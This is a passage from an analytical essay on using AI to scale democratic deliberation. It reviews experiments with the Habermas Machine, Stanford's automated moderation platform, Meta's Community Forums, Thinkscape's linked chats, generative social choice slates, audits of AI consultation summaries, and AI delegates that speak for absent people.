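Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design is built on a narrow idea of democracy. People contribute in private, the machine does the rest, and the process counts as a success only if it ends in an agreed text. Participants cannot use it to discover that their positions are irreconcilable, although that can be a good result of a discussion. They also did not choose the questions, which a language model generated from examples the researchers had written. The researchers removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments.

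He also thinks the machine misuses the name of Habermas, who wanted people to be open to agreement while they argue. Habermas did not think a discussion had to end in agreement, and he held that any result must remain open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws a related lesson from the machine's critics, that people need to be able to trace and contest how a system has represented what they said.

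The point about the questions applies more to the experiments than to the machine, as Palomo Hernández accepts, because an assembly could choose its own questions. The point about agreement is harder to answer. Tessler and colleagues say that a common statement can set out a group's disagreements and so give it an agenda for further discussion. The machine could write such a statement, but it is trained to write statements that people endorse. If a blunt account of a conflict wins less support than a hopeful compromise, the simulated election will favour the compromise.

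### Combining AI statements with conversation

When Palomo Hernández wrote, only the machine's creators had tested it. Most later experiments have tried different systems in which people talk to one another. *Beyond Moderation*, from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes one called Dynamic Deliberation. Participants discuss an issue online, vote on consensus statements drafted by AI, and then return to the discussion with suggestions about what to focus on next. They preferred these conversations and their outcomes, and the effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views. This design answers Sætra's main objection because the statements interrupt the conversation without replacing it.

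Other results are less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real money between charities in a live chat. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. Participants still preferred having them, mainly because they seemed to make the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal by the researchers' measures. The facilitators also shifted the share of money that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Because participants liked and trusted a facilitator that influenced their decisions without significantly increasing agreement, their approval is a poor test of whether a mediator is fair.

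AI seems to help more when a group has to pool information. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose the best candidate when different members knew different facts. They chose correctly 56.5 percent of the time with AI facilitation and 32.6 percent without it. In many political disagreements, too, different people know different facts, such as those about the baker's deliveries and the key to the bollards. A mediator that got people to share these facts could be useful even if the group never agreed on a statement.

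## Experiments with many small groups run or linked by software

An AI mediator that serves one small group can reach a whole population only if very many groups can run at once. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform is built for this. It puts people into video calls of about ten and moderates each call automatically, so the organisers don't have to find and pay a moderator for every group. James Fishkin's lab developed it with Stanford computer scientists, and it follows the format of the Deliberative Poll.

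### How the Stanford platform runs a group

Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue and gets 45 seconds, so one turn each for ten people takes seven and a half minutes. The software prompts people who have said little, intervenes when it detects uncivil language, and transcribes the discussion almost instantly. It takes the group through an agenda of proposals, each with a few opening arguments for and against.

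Members decide when to move on by voting on whether they have discussed a proposal enough and covered both sides. They also choose their two most important questions for a plenary session, where a panel of experts with differing views answers questions from the groups. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) calls the platform "AI-assisted" because it leaves such decisions to the group. The platform's queue and timer hardly need AI, and the main American experiment took place a year before ChatGPT came out.

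### A weekend on climate and energy

In September 2021, 962 Americans in 104 groups used the platform to discuss climate and energy policy over a weekend. Another 661 people answered the same questions but did not deliberate. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, drew both samples from one nationally representative panel. Members of both samples completed questionnaires in early August and late September 2021, and again in October 2022.

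Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of the 72 proposals, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. This figure comes from comparing participants' answers with their own earlier ones, so it could include changes in everyone's views that summer. For the more informative comparison with the control group, Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 27 most polarised questions, on which at least 15 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans started at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 10. Participants' answers to 22 of these questions changed significantly compared with the control group's.

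To measure the size of the change, the researchers averaged each person's 27 answers into a score from 0 (most favourable to climate action) to 10 (least). In their simplest model, deliberation changed a person's score by 0.226 − 0.170 × the starting score. Someone who started at 8 moved about 1.1 points further towards climate action than a similar person in the control group, while someone who started at 2 moved about 0.1 points further. Deliberation therefore narrowed the six-point gap between them by about one point.

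The parties came closer mainly because Republicans moved. Republican support for climate action rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more on many issues, though most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas. Democrats became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear power plants. Fishkin and colleagues count any narrowing of the gap between the party averages as depolarisation, even if only one party moves. A sceptic might suspect that the event favoured one side, although the organisers tried to balance the briefing materials and expert panels.

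### Reasons, and votes a year later

The researchers also looked for signs that reasons had caused the shift. They asked how strongly people agreed with four statements about climate change, including one that human emissions cause rising temperatures. Among people who started at 8 on the policy score, deliberators' agreement rose about 1.2 points more than that of controls. Each extra point of agreement went with a shift of about 0.35 points towards climate action among deliberators, compared with 0.21 among controls.

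This pattern would appear if people had learned something and revised their policy views accordingly, but the causation could also run the other way. Someone who came to like wind farms because a neighbour in the group earned money from one might then find it easier to agree that the planet is in danger.

The most surprising result concerns the midterm elections of 2022. Among people who said climate was extremely important to their vote, deliberators were about 10 percent more likely than controls to want Democrats to control Congress. Among those who said it was unimportant, deliberators were 23 percent less likely to want this. The researchers found no such pattern for crime or threats to democracy, which the groups had not discussed. They conclude that deliberation had helped people connect their views on policy with their vote. (The paper prints the key coefficient as 0.717, probably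 a misprint for about 0.17, since the larger number would imply a gap far wider than 10 percent.)

Fishkin and colleagues did not observe how anyone actually voted, and some of the effects were very small. They estimated how much deliberation had raised the importance people placed on climate by changing their worry, beliefs and knowledge. The largest of the six estimates was 0.10 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The corresponding effects on which party people wanted to control Congress were about half a percentage point or less. Any effect a year after a single weekend would be remarkable, but effects this small are not evidence that the weekend would transform an election.

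The experiment compares people who deliberated with people who didn't. Deliberating included reading the briefing materials, hearing the experts and talking in a group, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the conversation. The two samples were also separate from the start, and people willing to give up a weekend may differ from people willing to fill in a questionnaire in ways that weighting cannot correct.

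### Automated and human moderators

The climate experiment had no groups with human moderators, so it could not show whether human moderators would have done better. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) offers a rough comparison from an earlier exercise in Japan. It found that the platform performed about as well as a previous in-person deliberation on a very similar topic, but the two events involved different people at different times.

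In an experiment, the organisers of the Citizens' Parliament recruited 671 people from a random sample of 30,000 Finns and randomly assigned them to meet in person with a human moderator, meet on Zoom with a human moderator, or use the automated platform. All participants discussed two citizens' initiatives on drug policy and two on fuel prices, in groups of about ten.

*Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode*, by Herne and Grönlund, reports that in all three settings people learned about the issues, their opinions moved in the same direction and they became less polarised. The amount of change differed only slightly between settings. Support for legalising cannabis rose and support for lifting the excise duty on diesel fell, according to Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*. Kaisa Herne notes there that automated moderation is considerably cheaper.

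This is good evidence that software can replace a moderator in a well-prepared group of ten. But if the groups were split about evenly among the three settings, each had only about 22, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It also measured mainly opinions and knowledge. Backström, Grönlund and colleagues, in *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, set out to compare the three settings on political trust and on people's ability to take another's perspective. Earlier research had found less consistent effects on such qualities than on opinions.

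Cheaper moderation also doesn't solve the problem of recruitment. The 671 participants were only about 2 percent of the 30,000 people in the sample.

### More discussions or one larger discussion?

The 104 American groups had the same agenda and briefing materials, so they were at least discussing the same question. But when somebody made a new argument, only the others in that video call heard it.

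Running more small groups increases the number of people who hear an argument, but not the share of groups that do. Suppose one person in a hundred would think to mention that a closed coal plant leaves behind a grid connection that a solar farm could use. A random group of ten has just under a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>) of including such a person. The argument would therefore come up in about ten of 100 groups, or about ten million of 100 million.

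The plenary sessions link the groups weakly, because all groups can hear the answer to one group's question, but that answer comes from an expert rather than another group. Time for answers is also limited. If all 104 groups sent two questions to a single panel and each answer took three minutes, the panel would need more than ten hours. Software could merge duplicate questions, but there might still not be time to answer a question that only one group asked.

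Running groups in parallel therefore produces more discussions rather than one larger one. In a deliberative system, a change in one part should cause changes in others, but if one of the 104 groups had never met, the other 103 would have gone on almost exactly as they did.

This matters less for Fishkin and colleagues, who hope that many more voters will form considered views before an election, as in Fishkin and Ackerman's plan for a national day of deliberation. A voter can benefit from a good conversation with nine people even if nothing they say reaches other groups. It matters more if the aim is for members of a whole population to answer one another's arguments.

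### Meta's Community Forums

The largest use of this format was Meta's 2022 Community Forum, in which nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part. In groups of ten, that would be about 650 discussions, over six times as many as in the American climate experiment. Including eight billion people would take about 1.2 million forums of that size.

In a later forum, held in October 2024, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how AI agents should treat their users, while about 1,000 others served as controls. Participants wanted AI agents to let users actively choose what the agents remember. The event was in effect five independent deliberations, one in each country, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Meta could compare the five sets of results, but a participant in Nigeria could not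 hear and answer an objection from Turkey.

Meta was also free to ignore the results. Siu (2025), associate director of the Stanford lab that runs such forums, welcomes them in *Let the Public Govern AI* but argues that voluntary experiments by companies are not enough.

### Groups that pass points to one another

Conversational swarm intelligence tries to link groups that talk in parallel. Louis Rosenberg and colleagues at the company Unanimous AI developed the method and built a platform for it called Thinkscape. They took the idea from schools of fish. Each fish reacts to only a few neighbours, but these neighbourhoods overlap, so a change of direction spreads quickly through the whole school. People can't easily take part in several conversations at once, so Thinkscape uses AI agents to connect the groups.

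The system divides a large group into text chats of about four to seven people and adds an AI agent to each. A language model reads the messages in batches, picks out new suggestions and the reasons for and against them, and estimates how strongly people feel. It then passes a summary to another chat, where the agent presents the point in the first person, like any other member. The members can react to it, and their reactions may be passed on in the same way. In the first version, each agent passed points to a neighbouring chat, but in a later version, a matchmaking program could send them to any chat.

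In the dispute over the closed road, an agent could tell a second group that the baker's flour arrives by lorry from the end that would close. Someone in that group might suggest deliveries before 8 a.m., and another agent could take the suggestion back to the baker. This would count as a reply in the loose sense and might come close to the strict one. But if the second group asked how often the lorry came, its agent could answer only from what the baker had already typed.

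Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023), in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights*, tested the system on 81 Republican voters in 15 chats. The voters had six minutes to decide which of six candidates for their party's presidential nomination would win the most support from the American public. They chose Ron DeSantis, and the system recorded 410 reasons for and against the candidates, about five per person. But about 70 percent of participants supported DeSantis throughout, so participants mostly gave reasons for a choice that most of them had already made.

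The system also chose the final answer without a vote by the participants. A language model judged from their messages how much each person liked each candidate answer, on a scale from −3 to +3, and the one with the highest average won. Anyone who said nothing about a candidate counted as 0. A shy supporter could therefore have less influence than a talkative one, although each would have had one vote in a ballot.

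### What the experiments compared

Later tests used larger groups or tasks with a measurable result. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), groups took an IQ test. The paper also summarises earlier experiments with 48 and 245 people. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), people chose fantasy football players. A brainstorming study described by Carnegie Mellon University measured which system participants preferred.

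| People in the linked network | Task | Comparison | Result for the linked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 30 | Choose football players each week for 11 weeks | Individuals answering a survey | Did better than 66 percent of them |
| About 35 | Answer IQ test questions | Individuals, and a simulated vote | 80.5 percent correct, against 45.7 and 64.1 percent |
| 48 | Discuss the effects of AI | One ordinary chat room | 51 percent more content, more evenly shared |
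| 75 | Brainstorm | Ordinary text chat | Participants preferred it |
| 245 | Estimate the number of gumballs in a jar | Average of survey answers | Half the error |

None of these comparisons includes small groups with no link to other groups. In the experiment with 48 people, for example, the linked participants were in small chats while the others shared one large chat room. People tend to say more in smaller groups, as the Vermont town meetings showed, so the difference may have had nothing to do with the AI agents.

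The IQ test also doesn't show how much the agents helped. Each network of about 35 people, split into seven chats of five, had four minutes to solve each visual puzzle. Rosenberg and colleagues tried to isolate the agents' effect by simulating a vote among people who had taken the test alone. The simulated groups got 64.1 percent right, 16 points less than the linked groups. But the simulated voters never talked to anyone, so the difference could come from the conversations within each chat, the links between chats, or the way the system weighed people's confidence.

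Conversation within each chat, without links between groups, could be enough to produce the linked networks' accuracy. On the harder half of the questions, the average individual was right 29.5 percent of the time and the linked networks 70.1 percent. If every question were equally hard, the chance that at least one person in a random group of five knew the answer would be 1 − 0.705<sup>5</sup>, or about 83 percent. An unlinked group in which that person always convinced the others would therefore do better than the linked networks. Real groups would do worse than this, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would score below 70 percent.

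Most political questions are also unlike puzzles and gumballs, which have a correct answer that one person can point out to the rest.

The researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Three Unanimous AI employees wrote the 2023 paper, and the later papers mostly add co-authors from Carnegie Mellon. Unanimous AI markets Thinkscape and has patented the method, and its *New Study* advertises the technology as proven to help teams deliberate "faster and far more accurately". The measurements may still be right, but the company has a reason to choose comparisons that its product is likely to win. Comparing Thinkscape with the same small chats left unlinked would be a much harder test than comparing it with a survey or a single chat room.

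### Could linked groups grow to billions?

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that their network could connect thousands or even millions of people, though the largest test they had reported by early 2024 had 245. Spreading one argument would be relatively easy. If every chat that received it passed it to one new chat each minute, the number of chats reached would double each minute, and the argument could reach all 1.6 billion chats of five people in 31 minutes. Most messages would be badly distorted after 31 retellings, but software can store the original wording and send it directly to every chat.

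Choosing among arguments would be harder, because a chat that received one outside point a minute could consider only sixty in an hour. In the current design, strongly supported ideas spread faster than weakly supported ones. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as protection against loud individuals, who can dominate only their own small chat. They add that a good argument can overcome early scepticism. But an argument that matters mainly to a small minority would often start in a chat where nobody else shares the concern. If it didn't persuade the other four members, it might never reach the people elsewhere who do share it.

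The company's newest study used random assignment, which could also properly test the links between groups, although this study did not link any. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) asked groups of four or five baseball fans to predict the results of games. For each question, a random half of the groups had an AI agent that searched the internet and volunteered relevant facts. Groups picked the winner 76.4 percent of the time with the agent and 60.0 percent of the time without it. The agent made no significant difference when they predicted the total number of runs.

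The researchers switched the agent on and off from one question to the next, so each group served partly as its own control. They could do the same with an agent that carried arguments from other groups instead of facts from the internet. If people changed their minds more often when the agent was on, or could explain an objection that nobody in their own group had raised, the link between groups would be the likely cause.

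## Whether AI summaries keep what people said

In a discussion among billions, almost everyone would know other people's views only from summaries, whether software links small groups or collects written opinions, so they couldn't answer an argument that the summaries left out. A summary short enough to read in an evening has to drop nearly everything eight billion people wrote, so it matters which views and arguments it keeps. Some researchers have tried to prove that a summary can treat groups fairly, and others have compared summaries with what people wrote.

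### Five statements for 100 people

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes publishing a short list of statements, called a slate. Unlike the Habermas Machine's single statement, a slate can include statements that contradict one another. A language model writes statements to suit particular groups of people and predicts, from what a person has written, how highly that person would rate any statement.

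Suppose 100 people write about the voting age and the slate has room for five statements, so that each statement stands for 20 people. The procedure looks for a statement that 20 people would all rate highly. More exactly, it picks the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It adds this statement to the slate, sets its 20 strongest supporters aside, and repeats the search among the remaining 80, until everyone has a statement. The result might look like this:

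| View | People | Place on the slate |
|---|---|---|
| Vote at 16 in all elections | 45 | Two statements, standing for 40 of them |
| Keep the voting age at 18 | 25 | One statement, standing for 20 of them |
| Try 16 in local elections first | 20 | One statement, standing for all of them |
| Raise the voting age to 21 | 10 | No statement of their own |

The remaining 20 people want three different things, so they share a fifth statement that none of them minds too much, perhaps a call for a referendum on any change.

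Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure achieves what they call balanced justified representation. If people rate statements from 0 to 6, there can't be 20 people who would all give some other statement at least a 5 while each rating their assigned statement below 5. The same is true with any other rating in place of 5, and for any statement someone might write, including those the model never produced.

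To prove this, suppose 20 such people existed. All 20 were still available at the start of the round in which the procedure first set one of them aside, so it could have chosen the statement they would all rate at least 5. Because the procedure always picks the statement with the highest 20th-best rating, the one it chose must have earned at least a 5 from everyone it set aside in that round. That includes at least one of the 20, so the supposedly neglected group can't exist.

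This protects groups less than it may seem. Once one of the 20 gets a good statement, the other 19 are too few to claim one. The ten people who want to raise the voting age are also too few. With five statements for eight billion people, a group would need at least 1.6 billion members to claim one. A slate of 1,000 statements would lower the threshold to eight million people, but it would take more than three hours to read at fifty words per statement.

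The guarantee also covers only views that enough people share, but an argument can matter a great deal even if only one person makes it. In the dispute over the closed road, a slate of five statements would guarantee a place only to views shared by at least six of the thirty households. It could represent every large group on the street fairly and still omit the flour deliveries, which only the baker had mentioned.

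### What the proof assumes about the model

The proof assumes the model always finds the best possible statement and predicts every rating correctly. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* criticises this assumption, because prompting a model to maximise something doesn't mean it will.

Fish and colleagues tested the assumption with GPT-4o, using detailed answers about abortion from 100 US residents. The model's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two people's ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. It was worse at working out which people could agree on a statement, so the researchers used a clustering program for that and had the model write the text.

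Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia show in *Generative Social Choice* (2025) that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes larger errors. For instance, it might protect only groups of at least 30 people instead of 20, or only groups that dislike their assigned statement by a wider margin. They also limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would make the sides look equally popular, so their rule gives the majority's view nine-tenths of the words. Their program, PROSE, did better than four simpler methods on drug reviews and a Polis discussion.

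Size is also a problem, because the model has to read what people wrote. Fish and colleagues prove that with 100 people and five statements, no procedure can guarantee fair representation if the model can only write for up to 16 people at a time. In the worst cases behind this result, every small group has a statement that only its members like, and these statements crowd out the ones with broad support. Real opinions are probably more orderly. If so, the model can work from a random sample that doesn't have to grow with the population.

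However, the sample size in their proof grows with the fourth power of the number of statements, and 1,000 to the fourth power is a trillion. The proof therefore supports a short slate for the whole planet, but not one long enough to protect small minorities. A smaller sample may well be enough in practice.

### A trial on abortion

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues used the 100 answers to produce five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but also the view that it should be legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 US residents then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Eighty-four of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

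This is a good result, but the procedure may account for only a little of it. When GPT-4o simply wrote five statements from the same answers, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings. Abortion is also a familiar subject in the United States, with well-known camps, so five statements may cover it better than they would a new question. The 84 satisfied people had contributed nothing to the slate. The slate described their views well, which is useful for a poll, but this isn't uptake because no one had heard from them.

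### Testing summaries on thousands of opinions

Most AI summaries come with no guarantee, so the only way to judge them is to compare them with what people wrote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a large test of this kind. For each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping and online identity, 300 Americans wrote an opinion and language models summarised the opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers could use it.

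The researchers trained a small program to predict these ratings and used it to score 18 models from 2025 or earlier, which newer models have since overtaken. The average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 out of 1, so the choice of model made little difference. The program's predictions were rough, with a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best general-purpose language model reached only about 0.20, so asking one chatbot to check another's summary was a poor substitute for asking the people the summary was meant to represent.

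To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes were represented less well in the summaries than the others, by up to 0.08 points on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that a program identified as unusual, such as the view that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, also scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. Among people picked at random, the gap was at most 0.002, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

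These gaps are consistent but fairly small. There was also little overlap between the people who felt they were in a minority and those whose opinions were unusual. For example, one person who felt alone was unsure about tariffs, as many others were. So a summariser that gave extra space to everyone who felt unheard would still miss many rare arguments.

The scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The paper treats this as a sign that models can't make use of larger sets. But the researchers scored each summary against all the opinions it was supposed to cover, so a model that scores as well with 300 opinions as with 100 has arguably done a harder task. Either way, a few hundred opinions, or even a thousand, are far fewer than eight billion.

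### Canada's consultation on AI

Canada collected more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people for its national AI strategy. Language models sorted the responses, staff reviewed the work at several stages, and officials used the results to draft a report. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared two of the government's six-sentence summaries with about 5,250 responses on education and on public trust.

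Mahajan used software to measure how close in meaning each response was to the nearest summary sentence. As a baseline, he replaced the six summary sentences with six randomly chosen responses. The official summaries scored 9.1 and 8.0 percent worse than this baseline. The random responses may have scored better partly because they were informal, like the responses they were compared with. Mahajan also notes that the measure can't distinguish leaving a view out from generalising it fairly. If someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions concerns about job displacement, the score falls even though the summary still includes the point.

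Mahajan's headline result is that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9 percent of respondents on education and 15.3 percent on trust. He counts people as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average. On a bell curve, about 16 percent of people fall below that line however good the summary is, so these two figures are little evidence of how well the summaries represented people.

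The people who fell below the line included 88 percent of a group of 193 who distrusted technology and its oversight, and 79 percent of a group of 173 who criticised how schools use technology, but none of the 335 who wrote about workforce skills. The summaries seem to have missed some fundamental objections, though the pattern is less clear-cut than Mahajan suggests. Fewer than 1 percent of a group sceptical about AI in education fell below the line, compared with half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation.

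Scores also varied with how people wrote, with short responses scoring lower and assertive ones higher. People left out of the summary on one topic were much more likely to be left out of the summary on the other. Some people may therefore be left out repeatedly because of how they write.

Mahajan goes too far in calling the selection of concepts "inconsistent with good-faith compression". The summaries contained only 13 and 18 percent of the key phrases in the responses, but six sentences could not hold most of the more than 2,200 phrases. He also attributes the gaps to the way language models summarise, although officials drafted the report and may have chosen what to leave out. To tell whether the AI or the officials caused the gaps, somebody would need to compare the report with a summary written without AI. People may do no better, since research cited in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*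 (2026) found that the reference summaries used to judge AI can leave out perspectives too.

### Whose language and values the models favour

One possible reason writing style matters is that developers typically train summarisers on formal texts such as news articles and government reports (Sharoff, 2026, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*). If a city council used one to process comments on a building plan, the summariser might misread or overlook informal comments, and so favour people who know how officials write.

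There is some direct evidence that AI summaries preserve some speakers' meaning better than others'. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) tested three small language models on life-story interviews. One preserved the meaning of Black men's stories less well than any other group's. All three repeated about the same number of original words for every group, so a check that only compared wording would have missed this difference.

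Predictions of what people want can also be less accurate for some groups than others. Sharoff describes an EU-funded project in which language models predicted policy choices more accurately for people who were liberal, college-educated or younger. If the same is true of the predictions behind a slate, Fish and colleagues' guarantee will be least reliable for older, conservative and less educated people. But Sharoff points out that models can also make official language easier to follow. In another project, 92 to 96 percent of the sentences tested from European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying for readers such as migrants and people with intellectual disabilities.

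The models' own apparent values are a related concern. The Economist gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. The questions place people on two scales, from traditional to secular and from emphasizing economic security to emphasizing personal freedom, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), which quotes the Economist article. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that some models gave more secular or individualist answers than any society on Earth, and that the models as a whole showed a narrower range of moral views than the world's people do. She worries that a summary of humanity's views could reflect one narrow set of cultural values.

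That is a reasonable fear, but survey answers are only indirect evidence about summaries. A model that gives secular answers may still summarise a religious argument accurately, just as a secular journalist can. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) cites a study that tested summaries directly and found that models favoured left-of-centre positions on social media. However, it tested GPT-2 and other early models, which are far weaker than today's.

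Landemore suggests having several models discuss the public's input, to record their disagreements, and reporting the results by region, to keep real differences visible. Reporting by region seems safer, because several models could easily miss the same things. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that US values persist even in Chinese models.

### Standards for a summary

In a Reboot Democracy essay on compression, Beth Simone Noveck proposes standards for governments that use AI to listen to the public. Summaries should be faithful to what people said and preserve their disagreements. Readers should be able to trace each claim to its source, and the people represented should be able to contest it. What a government hears should also be clearly connected to what it decides.

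Tracing claims to their sources is already practical. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that summarises public comments at local government meetings. Each summary cites the comments it draws on, and readers can select a comment to watch the speaker make it on video. This helps readers catch invented or distorted claims, but not omissions, because every sentence in a summary can have a genuine source even when the summary leaves out whole groups.

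Finding omissions requires starting from the comments and looking for each one in the summary. Mahajan's open-source tool, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, does this and can produce pages where participants check whether a summary represents them. It helps officials find responses that deserve another look, but it relies on the same similarity scores, which can mistake a fair generalisation for an omission. Such an audit also requires the original responses, which Canada released.

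One way to avoid distorting people's words is to publish a selection of them unchanged. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared ways of selecting opinions from Remesh, where participants vote on one another's statements. No method was best by every democratic measure, but a rule that combined balanced representation with a preference for varied opinions gave the best compromise for lists of up to about five opinions. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) ranked comments about campus protests and found that guaranteeing large groups a place improved representation without lowering the other measures of conversational quality.

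Votes can also show whether a summary has preserved disagreement. Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on the AI's slate and on statements by other participants. In the example with 100 people, the slate would be rejected if the votes on one of those statements showed that 20 people lacked the representation the guarantee promises. This check doesn't require anyone to trust the model's predictions, though it covers only the statements people vote on. Hafid and colleagues say that checking balanced representation exactly is impractical for consultations with tens of thousands of votes, so large ones would have to use approximations.

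Testing the text of a summary can't show whether a government will act on it, and a right to contest the summary depends on someone having the duty and the time to reply. Software can collect objections as easily as opinions. But if eight billion people contributed and one in a hundred objected to the summary, officials would receive 80 million objections and would probably need AI to summarize those too.

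## Whether an AI agent can speak for an absent person

Summaries, opinion maps and AI mediators save people some reading, but people still have to turn up and say what they think. In 2018, the researcher César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a software agent that would know their views and take part in politics for them. He called this augmented democracy. Voters today mostly choose between parties that each offer a bundle of policies, so somebody who likes one party's tax plan and another's forestry plan has to give up one of them. Bundles spare voters from studying hundreds of proposals, which few people want to do. An agent could do the studying and take a separate position on each proposal.

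In an augmented democracy, each citizen would control their own AI agent, whereas an "AI mayor" would put a single AI in charge. One such candidate won 4,013 votes in Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, in 2018 but only 516 in 2022, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026).

### What a faithful delegate would have to do

One way to test an AI delegate is to check whether it says exactly what its user would have said. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) call an agent that passes this test a digital clone, and argue that the test is too strict in one way and too lenient in another.

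The test is too strict because wording often makes no difference. In the dispute over the closed road, the nurse might have written that an ambulance could lose minutes at the bollards. If the agent writes "Please keep the road passable for emergency vehicles" and the neighbours reach the same decision, the nurse has lost nothing. The test is also too lenient because it is applied to one reply at a time, while small errors can add up over a conversation. If the agent makes the worry sound minor, nobody may mention the ambulance crews' key, which would change the rest of the discussion.

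Jarrett and colleagues therefore judge agents by results. Let *π* stand for how the real people would behave, *π′* for how the group behaves once agents replace some or all of them, and *τ* for the procedure that turns what everyone says into a decision. Each participant *i* attaches a value *g<sub>i</sub>* to each possible decision. The agents are faithful if, for every participant,

E[*g<sub>i</sub>* | *π′*, *τ*] = E[*g<sub>i</sub>* | *π*, *τ*]

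The E stands for an average, because the same discussion could end differently on different days. The group's decision must be worth as much to each member, on average, as the one it would have reached if the absent people had come. Jarrett and colleagues score imperfect agents by the largest gap between the two sides across all the procedures the agents might face. They prove that a perfect clone always meets the standard, but that an agent can meet it without being a clone.

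The standard is easy to meet in a large group, because one vote rarely changes the result. If 17 of 30 households want to close the road and an agent wrongly votes against closure for one of those 17, the closure still passes 16 to 14. Among a million voters, an agent could vote at random for one person and the decision would almost certainly be the same.

The standard becomes demanding only when agents replace many people at once, and then the direction of their errors can matter more than the number. Suppose 52 percent of a million people support a plan. If each agent has a one-in-five chance of reporting the opposite of its user's view, about 51.2 percent of the agents will support the plan, and it passes. If the agents instead report one in ten supporters as opponents and make no other errors, support falls to 46.8 percent and the plan fails, even though they make only about a quarter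 as many errors.

### Agents that wrote other people's critiques

Jarrett and colleagues, some of whom had helped create the Habermas Machine, tested their idea on data from it, covering 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the UK in groups of three to five. The agents replaced people in only one step, critiquing the machine's first draft. Each agent had its user's real opinion on the question, along with opinions and critiques that person had written on other questions. The researchers trained the agents on 1,332 of the discussions and tested them on the other 330, which involved different people and different questions.

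One participant supported a tax on great wealth but worried that the rich would leave if it was too severe. The larger of two trained agents agreed with the draft and added that the tax should not drive people out of the country. The smaller one agreed and praised the draft for capturing the nuances of the issue, but left out the participant's one reservation.

When critiques from trained agents replaced everyone's own, the revised statements scored about as high as those based on the real critiques, while untrained agents did clearly worse. But the scores came from a small model that predicts how strongly each person would agree with a statement, and no participant judged the results. Replacing just one person's critique made little difference even with a poor agent, partly because the machine tends to disregard a critique that is unlike the others. That makes the one-person test lenient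 and is a bad sign for anyone with an unusual objection.

The agents were also finishing a discussion that their users had begun by writing an opening opinion. Jarrett and colleagues suggest testing agents that write that opinion too. They built their agents to simulate discussions so that designers could improve a procedure before trying it on people. They do not advocate using the agents in place of accountable humans.

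### Predicting what a person would choose

An agent for somebody who is absent from the start has to work out what that person would think about a question they have never been asked. In 2024, Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo tested whether six language models, all now old, could do this. They used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained the models on data from half of the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education and political orientation.

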